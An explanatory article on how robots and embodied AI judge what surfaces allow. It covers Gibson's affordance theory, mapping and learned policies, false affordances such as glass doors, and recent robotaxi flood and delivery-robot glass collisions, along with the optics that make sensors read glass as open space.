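# When robots misread what a surface allows: glass barriers, cultural conventions and body size

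## What an affordance is and how a robot acts on one

An affordance is an action that an object, surface or place makes possible for a particular actor. A floor affords walking to a person, a cup affords drinking, and a doorway affords passage to anything that fits through it. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun from the verb "to afford", and *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, remains the usual starting point. Roboticists adopted the term because robots also have to work out which actions their surroundings allow. Before a robot rolls across a floor or grips an object, its software has to estimate whether the floor will support the robot or whether the object will stay in the gripper. The same is true of all embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a robot, vehicle or other machine.

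Gibson's chapter already contains three cases that give such systems trouble. A person who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway walks into it because the eye, like the robot's sensor, misses a property of the surface. A ledge at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but not for a small child, so whether it affords sitting depends on the actor's body. A postbox affords posting a letter only where people run a postal system, so its use depends on a community's practice.

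For example, a wheeled robot might have to cross an office lobby, pick up a cup from a table on the far side and bring it back.

### Support, measured relative to the animal

According to Gibson, a surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. An animal can stand on such a surface, and therefore walk and run on it. Gibson argues that all four properties must be measured relative to the animal, so physical measurements of the surface alone can't determine whether it affords support. The surface of a pond, for example, supports a water bug but not a cow.

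The same is true of the lobby floor. Suppose a metal grating with slots two centimetres wide covers a duct near the entrance. The grating is effectively flat for a robot with large wheels, but a robot on tiny castors gets stuck in it. If the grating bends under anything heavier than 60 kilograms, it is rigid for a 40-kilogram robot but not for a 90-kilogram one. The grating is the same in every case, so measuring it alone, however exactly, would not show which robots can cross.

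In this sense an affordance is a relation, which in Gibson's phrase "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer". *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025) compares what a cup offers a person with what it offers a spider. The person can drink from it, while the spider can hide in it when it is empty and drown in it when it is full. Psychologists still argue over whether an affordance is strictly a relation or a disposition of the object that needs a matching ability in the animal. The dispute changes little for someone building a robot, since on either view the judgement needs facts about both the surface and the body that will use it.

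Gibson also held that an affordance exists whether or not anyone perceives it. He was arguing against the Gestalt psychologists, in particular Kurt Koffka, who believed that an object's pull on a person came and went with the person's needs. Gibson thought the need affects only whether the person notices the affordance. The cup affords drinking even when the person isn't thirsty or the cup is hidden. If an affordance were whatever a robot's software reported, the software could never be wrong. But an affordance is a fact about the floor and the robot, so the software can report an action that isn't possible or overlook one that is.

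Robotics kept only part of Gibson's idea. *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents*, a 2021 review by Ardón, Pairet and colleagues, found that robotics work on affordances builds on the same three elements: a target object, an action to apply to it, and the action's effect. For example, pushing a ball makes it roll. The actor's body is not a separate element, though some versions add the agent's current state. The review also notes that affordances nobody has perceived are hard to put into a usable model, so working systems start from what the robot, or someone watching it, can detect. The most common way to collect data is to label pixels in colour or depth images, whereas Gibson had insisted that one need not classify or label a thing to perceive what it affords. These are sensible engineering choices, but they mean that much of what roboticists call an affordance is a label on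 an image.

### From sensor data to movement

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, divides an autonomous robot's work into seeing, thinking and acting. The robot turns raw signals into local observations of shapes and objects. Its software merges these over time into an estimate of where the robot is and what surrounds it, then chooses what to do. It turns that choice into a path and the path into motor commands, using feedback to correct for slips and disturbances.

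In the lobby, the chain starts with sensors. An ordinary camera records colour and brightness but not distance. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. If a pulse returns after a time t, the surface is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light, so a pulse takes about 20 billionths of a second to return from a wall three metres away. *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies* (Horaud, Hansard and colleagues, 2020) describes a second method, in which the device emits continuously modulated light and calculates the travel time from the phase shift between the outgoing and returning waves.

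A depth camera estimates a distance for each pixel of an image. Some models time light in one of these two ways. *Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy* (2025) describes two other methods. Some cameras compare two views of the scene and triangulate from the small displacement between them. Others project a known pattern of stripes or a grid and calculate depth from how the pattern bends.

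Learned perception comes next. It is any mapping from sensor data to judgements about the scene that engineers train on examples instead of writing by hand. For the errand, a neural network might label some pixels as floor, others as table, and a small patch as cup.

To cross the lobby the robot also needs to know where it can go, and the long-standing answer is an occupancy grid. The software divides the floor plan into small cells and stores for each one the probability that something occupies it. Elfes (2013), in *Occupancy Grids*, works out what one reading from an ideal range sensor does to the cells along its line of sight. If the sensor measures a distance r, then:

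- cells nearer than r get probability 0 and count as empty;
- the cell at r gets probability 1;
- cells beyond r stay at 1/2, since nothing has observed them.

Cells in indoor maps are typically 3 to 10 centimetres across, according to *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* (2012). With five-centimetre cells, a single beam that returns from a wall four metres away marks about 80 of them as empty. The cells marked empty make up the robot's free space, the part of the map it treats as safe to enter. *Memory-Efficient Boundary Map for Large-Scale Occupancy Grid Mapping* (2026), which deals with very large maps, still sorts every location into free, occupied or unknown.

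Real sensors are noisy, so the software combines many readings by Bayes' rule. If a reading is four times as likely to come from an empty cell as from an occupied one, the probability that the cell is occupied falls from 1/2 to 1/5 after one such reading and to 1/17 after a second. This works well when the errors are independent, but when they are not, ten repetitions of one mistake change the probability as much as ten sound readings would. Free space on the map is therefore an inference that can be wrong. *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* shows a map with several walls missing because the mapping method treated sonar signals that did not return directly to the sensor as evidence of open floor.

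Even a correct grid doesn't fully describe an affordance. Elfes notes that a cell could also store reachability, danger or reflectance, but restricts the paper to occupancy. A cell marked empty means that the sensor found nothing there. It doesn't show whether the floor underneath will bear the robot's weight or whether the gap is wide enough for its shoulders. Someone usually accounts for the robot's body later by entering settings. Nav2's *Obstacle Layer Parameters*, from the documentation of a widely used navigation package, include a minimum and a maximum height for the sensor returns that count as obstacles. A low robot can then ignore a tabletop that would stop a tall one, provided the person who configured it set the heights correctly.

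A planner then looks for a route. One common family of methods picks positions at random, tries to connect each to the route built so far, and keeps a connection only if it passes a collision check. The planner treats that check as a black box and has no other information about obstacles in the lobby, so an error in the map carries over into the plan. Finally, a controller turns the plan into wheel speeds.

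The stages run in parallel, at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a drone that detects objects about 30 times a second, plans 10 times and updates its three-dimensional map twice. A lobby robot with the same timings, moving at one metre per second, would travel half a metre between map updates.

A vision-language model can take over part of this work. It is trained on images and text together and can answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, such as where the cup is or which route around the sofa looks better. Some systems also use one to plan the movement. In *VAMOS*, Guaman Castro, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) trained one to take a single colour image and the coordinates of a goal, written as text, and return several candidate paths, each a sequence of points on the image.

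### Explicit and implicit affordances

An affordance can enter this chain explicitly, as a prediction that one part of the software passes to another. *VAMOS* does this with two models. Its vision-language planner learned from recordings of several different robots, so it may well propose a path up the stairs for a robot on wheels. A second, much smaller model therefore scores the proposed paths for one robot's body. It takes a map of terrain heights, a position and a heading, and returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that this robot can get through. Its training data came from simulation, where the researchers placed the robot on random terrain, ran it a short distance and recorded success or failure. Each path gets the score of its worst point, since the robot can't complete the path if it gets stuck anywhere along it.

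Guaman Castro and colleagues tested this at a spot where a staircase and a ramp lead side by side to the same raised floor. Without the scores, the wheeled robot headed for the stairs in four of ten runs and reached the top in six. With the scores, it chose the ramp in nine of ten runs and reached the top in nine. A four-legged robot using the same planner succeeded in every run, with or without the scores. Ten runs per condition is a small sample, and the team had tuned the planner on hand-drawn paths from the same spot so that it would offer both routes. The design is still close to Gibson's idea because the score for the same terrain changes with the robot's body.

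Picking up the cup calls for another kind of explicit label, a contact point or a heatmap over the image. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) label the place where the gripper will next touch something relevant to the task. They replay demonstrations in a simulator that reports every contact, project the contact point into the camera image and draw a blurred spot around it. While the gripper approaches a mug, the spot stays on the mug. Once the gripper has the mug, the spot moves to the plate where the mug should go. Every label contains exactly one spot of the same strength and none means "nowhere", so the labels teach the model where to act but not whether the action is possible.

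The implicit way is to train a policy end to end, without predicting affordances separately. One network maps sensor data and an instruction directly to movement, and it learns by imitating recorded demonstrations. If the instruction is in language, roboticists call the policy a vision-language-action model. As An and colleagues point out, the training signal for such a policy constrains only the trajectory. The network has to infer which object the instruction refers to, and which part of it to grasp, from correlations between pixels and later gripper positions. If the network learns that a robot can drive over carpet but not over a kerb, that knowledge is somewhere in its weights, and an engineer has no score to check before the robot sets off.

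In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, Salimpour and Hazara (2026) tested policies of this type on wheeled robots, mostly in simulation. The network received camera images, the robot's motion data and a command, such as to move forward and avoid collisions, and output forward and turning speeds. With only ten demonstrations to learn from, the best model succeeded in 8% of obstacle-avoidance runs with a colour camera alone, 30% with depth images added and 58% with lidar as well. Another model rose from 15% to 30% with depth but fell to 8% when lidar was also added, so an extra sensor does not always help. The best model also came to depend on lidar, and it often collided or stopped early when the researchers masked that input.

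Many recent systems mix the two approaches. *AffordVLA* (2026) describes one line of work that feeds masks, heatmaps or keypoints from a separate detector into the policy, which typically requires a lot of labelled data. Its own method uses an affordance model only during training, as a teacher that shapes the policy's visual features, so it adds no computation when the robot runs. An and colleagues trained their policy to predict the heatmap as a side task and passed the predictor's internal features to the part that generates movement. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, rose from 93.1% to 96.2%. When they let the heatmap training alter the main vision-language network too, success fell to 85.5%. Giving the policy perfectly correct heatmaps as an extra input also made it worse, by 5.6 points, which would be unexpected if the policy merely lacked the information.

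*Affordance2Action* (2026) compares the two kinds of interface, using one model to predict the relevant region of the image. The explicit version highlights that region in the image before the policy receives it, while the implicit version uses the region only to determine which internal features the policy draws on. In simulation, their success rates were 94.4% and 92.8%, compared with 87.8% for a policy given plain colour images. On a real robot, they succeeded 26 and 25 times out of 40, compared with 22 for the plain-image policy, but with so few trials, chance alone could explain these differences.

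## False affordances and how they lead to harm

A robot's software can get an affordance wrong, whatever method it uses. In the section of his chapter titled "Misinformation for affordances", Gibson describes two mistakes that people make with glass. An adult mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway, tries to walk through it and gets hurt. A baby refuses to crawl onto a sheet of plate glass that would easily hold it, because there is a drop underneath.

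The doorway has a false affordance, an action that appears possible but is not. Crossing the glass floor is a hidden affordance because it is possible but does not appear so.

### Glass mistaken for air

When a person walks towards a wall, its texture expands in the visual field, very rapidly just before contact. Psychologists call this looming, and it normally signals an impending collision. When a person walks towards an open doorway, the frame expands evenly on all sides and more of the room beyond comes into view. A clean glass door in a frame produces the same pattern as an open doorway, so the person steers for the middle of the opening and walks into the glass. Gibson thought that a little dirt or a few highlights on the surface would have prevented the accident.

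He attributed both mistakes to the fact that glass lets through the same light to the eye as air would. The adult takes the glass ahead for air and tries to walk through it, while the baby takes the glass underfoot for air and avoids it, even though it would hold.

The evidence about babies comes from the visual cliff, an experiment that the psychologists Eleanor J. Gibson (James Gibson's wife) and Richard Walk published in 1960. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* describes the apparatus as a heavy glass-topped table about four feet high, with a board across the middle. The shallow side had a chequered pattern directly beneath the glass, while the deep side had the same pattern several feet below, on the floor. The glass covered both sides, so no baby could fall.

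The researchers placed 36 babies, aged 6 to 14 months, on the board one at a time, and each baby's mother encouraged it to crawl. According to *Eleanor J Gibson*, from Psychology's Feminist Voices, 27 babies left the board, and only three of those crawled onto the deep side. Many babies patted the glass and felt a solid surface but still would not cross it. *There or not there?*, a review of research on transparent barriers by Marquardt, Cross and colleagues (2015), describes a pattern that fits this behaviour. Early evidence suggests that people rely more on sight than on touch when the two conflict close to the body.

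According to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, wariness of heights is absent at first and seems to grow with experience of moving about. Mothers report that for a period after crawling begins, a baby will go straight over the edge of a bed unless someone stops it. Textbooks often present the visual cliff study as proof that babies are born afraid of heights, but all 36 babies in it were old enough to crawl, so it could not show what they would have done before they had any practice. Rodkey, in *A brief history of Eleanor Gibson's visual cliff research*, warns that summaries of the study are prone to simplification and error.

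A later study, described in a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, found that babies who learn to avoid the drop while crawling don't apply the lesson when they start walking. They seem to learn their limits separately for each posture, which is close to the idea that an affordance depends on the actor as well as the surface.

Babies also use other people as evidence. *Decisions at the Brink* describes an experiment in which one-year-olds faced an apparent drop of only 30 centimetres. 74% of them crossed when their mothers looked happy, and none did when their mothers looked fearful. The article argues that several problems make the experiment hard to interpret.

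### What is possible and what appears possible

Gibson's two mistakes fit into a table that Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, drew up for designers of computer interfaces. Gaver separated whether an action is possible from whether any perceptual information suggests it. The table below gives examples of Gaver's four categories for a wheeled robot.

| | The action appears possible | The action does not appear possible |
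|---|---|---|
| The action is possible | Perceptible affordance: the robot detects an open doorway and drives through it | Hidden affordance: the robot stops at the edge of a glass floor panel that would hold it |
| The action is not possible | False affordance: the robot tries to drive through a clean, closed glass door | Correct rejection: the robot detects a brick wall and plans a route around it |

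Each cell is about one action, so the same object can belong in different cells for different actions. The glass door is a false affordance for passage but a hidden affordance for collision, since a collision is possible and nothing in the light reveals it. Gaver gives a similar example, a pit that affords falling even when brush conceals it.

The right cell also depends on the robot's sensors. A robot with an ultrasonic sensor as well as a camera may detect an echo from the glass door, which would make the door a correct rejection for that robot. But extra sensors don't help with every false affordance. Gaver points out that a vertical door handle suggests pulling even when the door is locked, and a sharper image of the handle wouldn't show whether it is locked.

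Designers often use a different term, "perceived affordance". It comes from Donald Norman, whose 1988 book on everyday objects brought affordances into design. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions, and Design*, regretted not having used the term throughout that book, because designers care more about what users believe they can do than about what they can actually do. A perceived affordance may or may not be real, so the term covers the whole left-hand column of the table, including both the open doorway and the glass door, whereas a false affordance is only the case where the perception is wrong. The path scores in *VAMOS* are perceived affordances in Norman's sense because they are predictions and can be wrong.

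A false affordance is also different from an ordinary classification error. In Gibson's example, the same stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, whatever anyone calls it. Similarly, a robot can mislabel a bench as a sofa and still drive around it, or correctly label a closed glass door as a door but judge it to be open and hit the glass. Sometimes a wrong label does cause the wrong action, as when someone mistakes quicksand for sand. But a test that scored only labels would mark the bench as an error and the glass door as correct, even though only the door led to a collision.

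### Why the errors differ in cost

Missing a real affordance can do less harm than acting on a false one. The babies who refused to cross the glass only missed a short crawl to their mothers, but an adult who walks into a glass door may need stitches. Similarly, a robot that stops in front of an open doorway loses a few seconds, but one that drives into a glass door may shatter it over anyone standing on the other side.

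A short calculation shows how sure a robot should be before it moves forward. Let p be the probability that a barrier blocks the way. Let C_stop be the cost of stopping when the way is clear, and C_collision the cost of going on when it is blocked, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of going is then p × C_collision, and the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × C_stop. Going is the cheaper choice when

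p × C_collision < (1 − p) × C_stop

Adding p × C_stop to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

p < C_stop / (C_stop + C_collision)

If a needless stop and a collision are equally bad, the robot should go whenever a barrier is less likely than not. If a collision is 100 times as bad, the robot should go only when the chance of a barrier is below 1/101, or about 1%. A robot that estimates a 98% chance that the way is clear should therefore stop.

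A system tuned for average accuracy can easily break this rule, because a needless stop and a collision each count as one error. Suppose a robot approaches 1,000 openings. The probability of a barrier is 0.1% for 800 of them and 5% for the other 200, which might contain glass. The most accurate policy is to drive through all of them, since a barrier is always unlikely. The robot is then right about 99% of the time, but its roughly 11 errors are all collisions, which together do as much harm as about 1,080 needless stops. A robot that follows the 1% rule stops at the 200 doubtful openings. It makes about 190 needless stops and has on average 0.8 collisions, which together do as much harm as about 270 needless stops. This is a quarter of the harm done by the first policy, although the robot is right only 81% of the time.

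The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Four consecutive sensor readings like those in the earlier map example lower the probability of a barrier from 1/2 to 1/257, well below the threshold. But if the laser passes through a glass door, all four readings are wrong for the same reason, and the robot can follow the rule exactly and still hit the door.

The penalties also change with the situation. If the damage from a collision is proportional to kinetic energy, halving the robot's speed cuts the collision penalty from 100 to 25 and raises the threshold to 1/26, or about 4%. A slower robot can therefore proceed safely with more doubt, as long as the danger is an impact. If a needless stop in a busy traffic lane carries a penalty of 10 instead of 1, the threshold at full speed also rises, to about 9%.

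### Cars in floodwater

In April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio entered a flooded lane, and the water swept it into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the car was on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April when it "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

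The car's software had detected the danger, so the car did not mistake the water for dry road, but it went on anyway. Gibson noted that ripples make water easy to recognise by sight. Its depth, which determines whether a car can get through, is much harder to see from above. Slowing down would have made sense in front of a pane of glass, but it helps much less when a car enters deep water, where the risk described in the notice is loss of control.

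The reason the software continued is not public. According to the notice, the cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, but the field for the cause of the defect is blank. The software may have underestimated the probability of deep water, given too little weight to the consequences of entering it, or lacked a rule for stopping on such roads.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when all the vehicles could drive as an interim remedy. It added weather-related controls and changed its maps, and was still developing a final remedy when it filed the notice in May. On 20 May another unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding had begun before any flash flood advisory. A restriction triggered by official warnings can't keep cars off roads that flood before a warning is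 issued.

The same storms showed how much disruption a stopped or stranded car can cause. One AJC videographer was in a Waymo that got stuck three times, and a commute that normally took 20 minutes took two and a half hours. On 18 November, several robotaxis in San Francisco could not navigate flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo paused its service there, and CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) attributes the pause to heavy rain and localised flooding. If a company sets C_stop too low, fewer of its cars will end up in creeks, but more will block the road.

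### Delivery robots and bus shelters

In March 2026, two delivery robots in Chicago made the mistake with glass that Gibson described. On 22 March, a Serve Robotics robot drove through a glass panel of a bus shelter in the West Town neighbourhood. On 24 March, a Coco Robotics robot broke the glass of a shelter in Lincoln Park. Both crashes happened in daylight, under cloud, at about 2°C.

The University of Pennsylvania GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three internal sensors had failed at the same time and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's own video. Coco's Carl Hansen said that the sensors had not malfunctioned, but that muted light had made the glass difficult to detect and a remote operator then chose to steer around a post and through the shelter.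 Both explanations come from company executives, not an independent investigation, and Kashani's does not make clear whether the sensors broke down or were working normally but did not register the glass.

Futurism's *Shelter in Place* describes footage of the Serve robot driving around a panel with an advertisement on it, then swerving back and hitting a panel without one. This suggests that the robot could detect the printed panel but not the clear one, though a single video can't rule out other causes. Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, made much the same point about dirt as Gibson had. He said bus shelters collect grime and snow over the winter, which makes them easier for robots to detect, and a rainstorm can wash the glass clear again. Kumar suspected that a change in light and reflections was involved in these crashes but said it was hard to know.

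Kashani said that the sensors normally cover for one another, so that when one fails the others catch it. This works if they fail for different reasons. If each of three sensors misses a pane once in 100 approaches, and the misses are independent, all three miss it once in a million. If all three miss it for the same reason, such as clean glass in flat light, the combined rate stays close to one in 100. (The next section explains why most optical sensors share this weakness.)

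Coco's case is odd because a person was involved. Coco responded by telling its operators never to take a robot through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks. Serve updated its software so that its robots slow down near shelters. In the calculation above, Serve's change reduces the harm from a collision, and Coco's rule removes the need to estimate p from the image.

No injuries from robots hitting glass have been documented. Serve said no injuries had been reported from its crash, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026). The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, also lists broken glass but no injuries for the two crashes. Such a crash could still hurt someone, since people sit and stand right behind those panels. Coco said its robots had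 covered more than a million miles of deliveries without another incident of this kind.

### People who walk into glass

People have been walking into glass for much longer than robots have, and their injuries are better recorded, though not as well as one might expect. Marquardt and colleagues cite reports of both children and adults colliding with glass doors and walls. People detect glass partly by expecting it in familiar places, such as window frames, and partly by noticing reflections and small distortions of what is behind it. They are most likely to miss panes that are very clear, smooth and frameless. A large panel can also fill the field of view, leaving its edges out of sight.

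UK workplace regulations require conspicuous markings on windows and glass doors, which make collisions less likely. Australian standards require laminated or toughened glass in doors, which reduces the risk of serious injury when someone walks into one.

The largest set of injury figures covers doors of every kind. *Children Treated in United States Emergency Departments for Door-Related Injuries, 1999-2008* (2012) estimates that about 1.39 million children and teenagers needed emergency treatment over those ten years. An impact with the door caused the injury in 42% of cases, or roughly 585,000. Only injuries from glass doors became more frequent with age. The study's abstract does not explain the difference. Older children may walk into glass more often because they move faster and more independently, or they may push on it harder.

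Smaller datasets give some idea of severity. In a Public Health Agency of Canada surveillance report on children's door injuries, 22.4% of the injuries happened when a child tripped or fell into the door. Sixty-one cases involved broken glass. Hospitals admitted five of those children, and another 36 needed medical follow-up after leaving the emergency department. For automatic doors, *Injury patterns and epidemiology of automatic door-related trauma* estimates 38,720 emergency visits in the United States between 2015 and 2024, of which 11% involved children.

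These figures show that collisions with doors are common and that broken glass can put a child in hospital. But none of them separates people who took glass for open space, the mistake Gibson described, from people who tripped, pushed too hard or got caught in a closing door, so they don't show how often that mistake is the cause.

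## Why optical sensors read glass as open space

Cameras, lidars and depth cameras all use visible or near-infrared light, most of which passes through ordinary window glass. When one of these sensors faces a clean pane, most of the light that reaches it comes from whatever is on the other side. Several sensors on the same robot can therefore miss the same glass bus shelter panel at once.

### How much light a pane reflects

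Light reflects wherever the refractive index changes. The index is the factor by which a material slows light, about 1 for air and 1.5 for window glass. When a beam meets the surface head-on, the share that reflects is

R = ((n₂ − n₁) / (n₂ + n₁))²

The front of the pane reflects (0.5 / 2.5)², or 4%, of the beam. The back reflects 4% of the remaining light. About 92% gets through (0.96 × 0.96), and about 8% reflects.

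A sensor could detect that 8% if it came back, but glass is so smooth that it reflects like a mirror. A beam that arrives 20° to one side of the perpendicular leaves 20° to the other side, away from the sensor. A painted wall is rough enough to scatter light in all directions, so some of it returns to the sensor from any angle. Glass reflects more light at a slant, about 9% per surface at 60°, but that light also goes away from the sensor.

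### What a lidar records

*Mapping with Reflection* (2019) lists three returns that a lidar may get when its beam hits glass: one from the pane, one from an object behind it, and one from an object on the robot's side that the reflected part of the beam hits. Light from the object behind the pane crosses the glass twice. About 92% gets through each time, so the return is still about 85% as strong as it would be without the glass.

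Many lidars on mobile robots report only one distance per beam. Foster, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *VisAGGE*, found that this is usually the distance of the brightest return, not the nearest. They put a pane one metre from a lidar and a plain wall one metre behind the pane. The glass gave a brighter return than the wall only within about 1° either side of the perpendicular, and at wider angles the lidar reported the wall. When there was nothing within 20 metres behind the pane, the lidar detected the glass over a much wider range of angles, because dust and tiny flaws scatter a little light back and there was no brighter return.

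Suppose a robot drives in a straight line towards such a pane, at 30° to the perpendicular, with a wall one metre behind the glass. When the lidar is one metre from the pane, its beams return the following:

- The beam perpendicular to the pane, 30° to one side of the robot's course, returns the correct distance of 1 metre. With its neighbours up to 1° away, it covers a strip of glass 3.5 centimetres wide.
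- The beam straight ahead reaches the glass after 1.15 metres, passes through and returns from the wall at 2.31 metres.

With five-centimetre cells, the software marks about 46 cells straight ahead as empty, including the one that contains the glass. Driving closer doesn't help, because the beam towards the point of impact meets the pane at 30° for as long as the robot keeps its course. The lidar beam therefore never hits that part of the glass at a right angle. Foster's lidar made 40 scans a second, so the four misleading readings in the earlier example would take a tenth of a second.

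The strip that did return a correct distance doesn't last on the map either. As the robot moves, the strip slides along the pane, and later beams pass through the cells it has left, which the map counts as evidence that those cells are empty. Foster and colleagues drove a wheelchair with a lidar around an atrium with glass walls, and an ordinary occupancy grid kept only 13% of the glass. They then changed the update rule so that a beam passing through a cell counted as evidence that it was empty only if the lidar had earlier detected something there from the same angle. With the same recording, the new map kept about 95%. The lidar had detected nearly all of the glass, but the ordinary grid erased most of it because it treated any surface visible from one angle as visible from all of them.

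### What depth cameras record

In a stereo camera, a point shifts between the two views by fB/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and Z is the distance to the point. With a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses five centimetres apart, a point on a glass pane two metres away would shift by 15 pixels, and a point on the wallpapered wall behind it, three metres from the camera, would shift by 10. But a clean pane has no marks to match, so the software matches the wallpaper pattern instead, finds a shift of 10 pixels and calculates a distance of three metres.

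If reflections spoil the match, the software may return no depth value. *Dex-NeRF* (2021) found that the RealSense, a stereo camera common in robotics, often left regions of unknown depth where transparent objects stood. Turning on the camera's projected light pattern, which helps with blank walls, made no visible difference.

A projected pattern helps only if it lands on the surface, and most of it passes through glass and lands on whatever is behind. Enough of the pattern may still show on the glass to help a little. *Is my Depth Ground-Truth Good Enough?* (2022) found that a stereo camera with a projector was significantly more accurate on glass and reflective objects than cameras that measure distance by timing light.

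Timed-light cameras have the lidar's problem at every pixel. Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, describe what one records when it faces a pane almost squarely. A small bright speckle appears where the light strikes the glass at a right angle, with the correct distance, and the glass around it shows up as empty space. (One of the authors is Vijay Kumar, who commented on the Chicago crashes.)

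Light from the pane and from the wall can also reach the same pixel. *Kinect Range Sensing* (2015) explains that the signals then add up and give a wrong distance. If a camera that measures phase shift receives equally strong reflections from two and three metres, it reports 2.5 metres, where there is nothing.

A missing distance reading is usually less dangerous than a wrong one. If the depth camera returns no reading, the map cells in that direction can stay unknown, and a cautious planner can avoid them. If it returns the distance to the wall behind the glass, the software marks the glass as free space.

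### What a single colour camera records

A model using a single colour camera has to infer distance from the picture. At a window, the picture mostly shows the room beyond, with a faint reflection of the room in front. The remaining clues to the glass are its frame, the reflections, and any smears or dust. *GlassFormer* (Grover, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) notes that these clues become unreliable in low light, under glare and on featureless panes. According to *SeeClear* (2026), even recent models such as Depth Anything V3 and MoGe-2 often give a transparent object the depth of its background.

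Sometimes an image doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the way ahead is open. In *Less Than Meets the Eye*, Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026) note that a corridor can look the same through an open doorway, through a window, in a mirror or on a screen. They generated scenes in which the direct view, the mirror and the screen produced matching images, and a classifier given a single view did no better than chance.

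Moving the camera can help distinguish a real corridor from one shown on a screen, because the near parts of a real corridor shift more than the far ones, while the picture on a screen shifts like a flat sheet. But in the basic model that Karim and colleagues use, a window and an open doorway produce exactly the same motion in the image. A robot therefore can't detect the pane by moving unless a reflection or some other mark reveals it, which is the same difficulty Gibson's pedestrian had at the glass door.

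### Mirrors and phantom space

Behind a window there is at least a real room. A mirror makes the sensor report a room that isn't there.

Suppose a lidar beam hits a mirror two metres away at an angle, bounces back into the room and strikes a chair 1.5 metres further along its path. The light returns the same way, and the software, which assumes the beam went straight, places the chair 3.5 metres away, behind the mirror. It then marks the map cells up to that point as empty, including those occupied by the mirror and the wall it hangs on. *Detection of Specular Reflections in Range* reports that large glass fronts can also produce phantom objects like this chair, because they reflect part of the beam.

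A lidar facing a mirror head-on detects it more easily than glass because the mirror reflects far more of the light. Foster and colleagues found that their method detected a mirrored wall slightly faster than glass and with less noise, though they had only one metre of mirror to test.

Models that estimate depth from pictures make the same mistake. Karim and colleagues ran twelve of them on 123 images from Mirror3D, a collection of scenes with mirrors. The models placed the surface behind the mirror's glass in 36.9% of cases.

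### Two correct depths for one pixel

More training data won't necessarily fix this, because the labels may be inconsistent. A pixel on a window has two correct depths, the distance to the glass and the distance to whatever is visible through it, and most depth models can output only one. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *One Scene, Two Depths*, argue that the choice is a convention a model learns from its training labels. A label from an ultrasonic sensor would give the distance to the glass, while one from a lidar might give the distance to the background. In computer-generated images, the label depends on the rendering software's settings.

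One test of whether depth models estimate the distance to the glass or to the background behind it used 3,161 photographs of glass, each with two marked points. In 1,378 of them, the point that was nearer on the glass was farther away in the background, so a model's ordering of the two points showed which surface its estimate matched. The largest model in the first Depth Anything series matched the background in 95.2% of these cases, while its successor matched the glass in 65.3%.

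Two further versions of that successor differed only in their tuning. The indoor version followed the glass in 69.6% of cases, and the outdoor version followed the background in 63.8%. On a standard test made up mostly of opaque scenes, they scored 94.8% and 93.7%. An engineer comparing only the standard test scores would have little reason to prefer either, although the indoor version is much more likely to treat a glass door as an obstacle.

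The preference can also change with the input. When Xu and colleagues gave the general version of the successor images filtered to emphasise edges, it followed the background in 84.1% of cases instead of 34.7%, without retraining. The effect was weak in several other models, and they warn against relying on it to separate the two surfaces.

*Marigold V2* (2026) traces its model's tendency to report the depth of the glass, not of what lies behind it, to Hypersim, a synthetic training dataset that labels transparent surfaces at the glass. Further training on labels for the deepest visible surface cut the model's average error behind glass from 13.7% to 8.2%. This helps with reconstructing the room beyond a window, but it would make the model worse at keeping a robot from hitting the glass.

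Another solution is to predict both depths. In *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass*, Wen, Zuo and colleagues (2025) released LayeredDepth, the first dataset with labels for several depths per pixel. They count a new layer wherever the line of sight passes from one material into another, so the front and back of a windowpane are the first two layers and the wall behind it is the third. Because no sensor can measure all of these reliably, the researchers labelled 1,500 photographs by hand, recording which points are nearer, and generated another 15,300 images by computer.

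The first test of existing models covered only the frontmost surface. The best model put four points in the correct depth order 70.4% of the time, compared with about once in 24 attempts for random guessing. Training another model, Metric3D V2, on the synthetic images raised its accuracy from 55.1% to 75.2%.

Predicting all the layers is harder. *SeeGroup* (Wen and Deng, 2026) raised accuracy on that task from 61.3% to 70.1% by letting the model assign surfaces to depth maps itself, instead of always sorting them from front to back. In the paper's example, a robot taking an item out of a plastic container needs the depth of the plastic to avoid hitting it and the depth of the item to grasp it.

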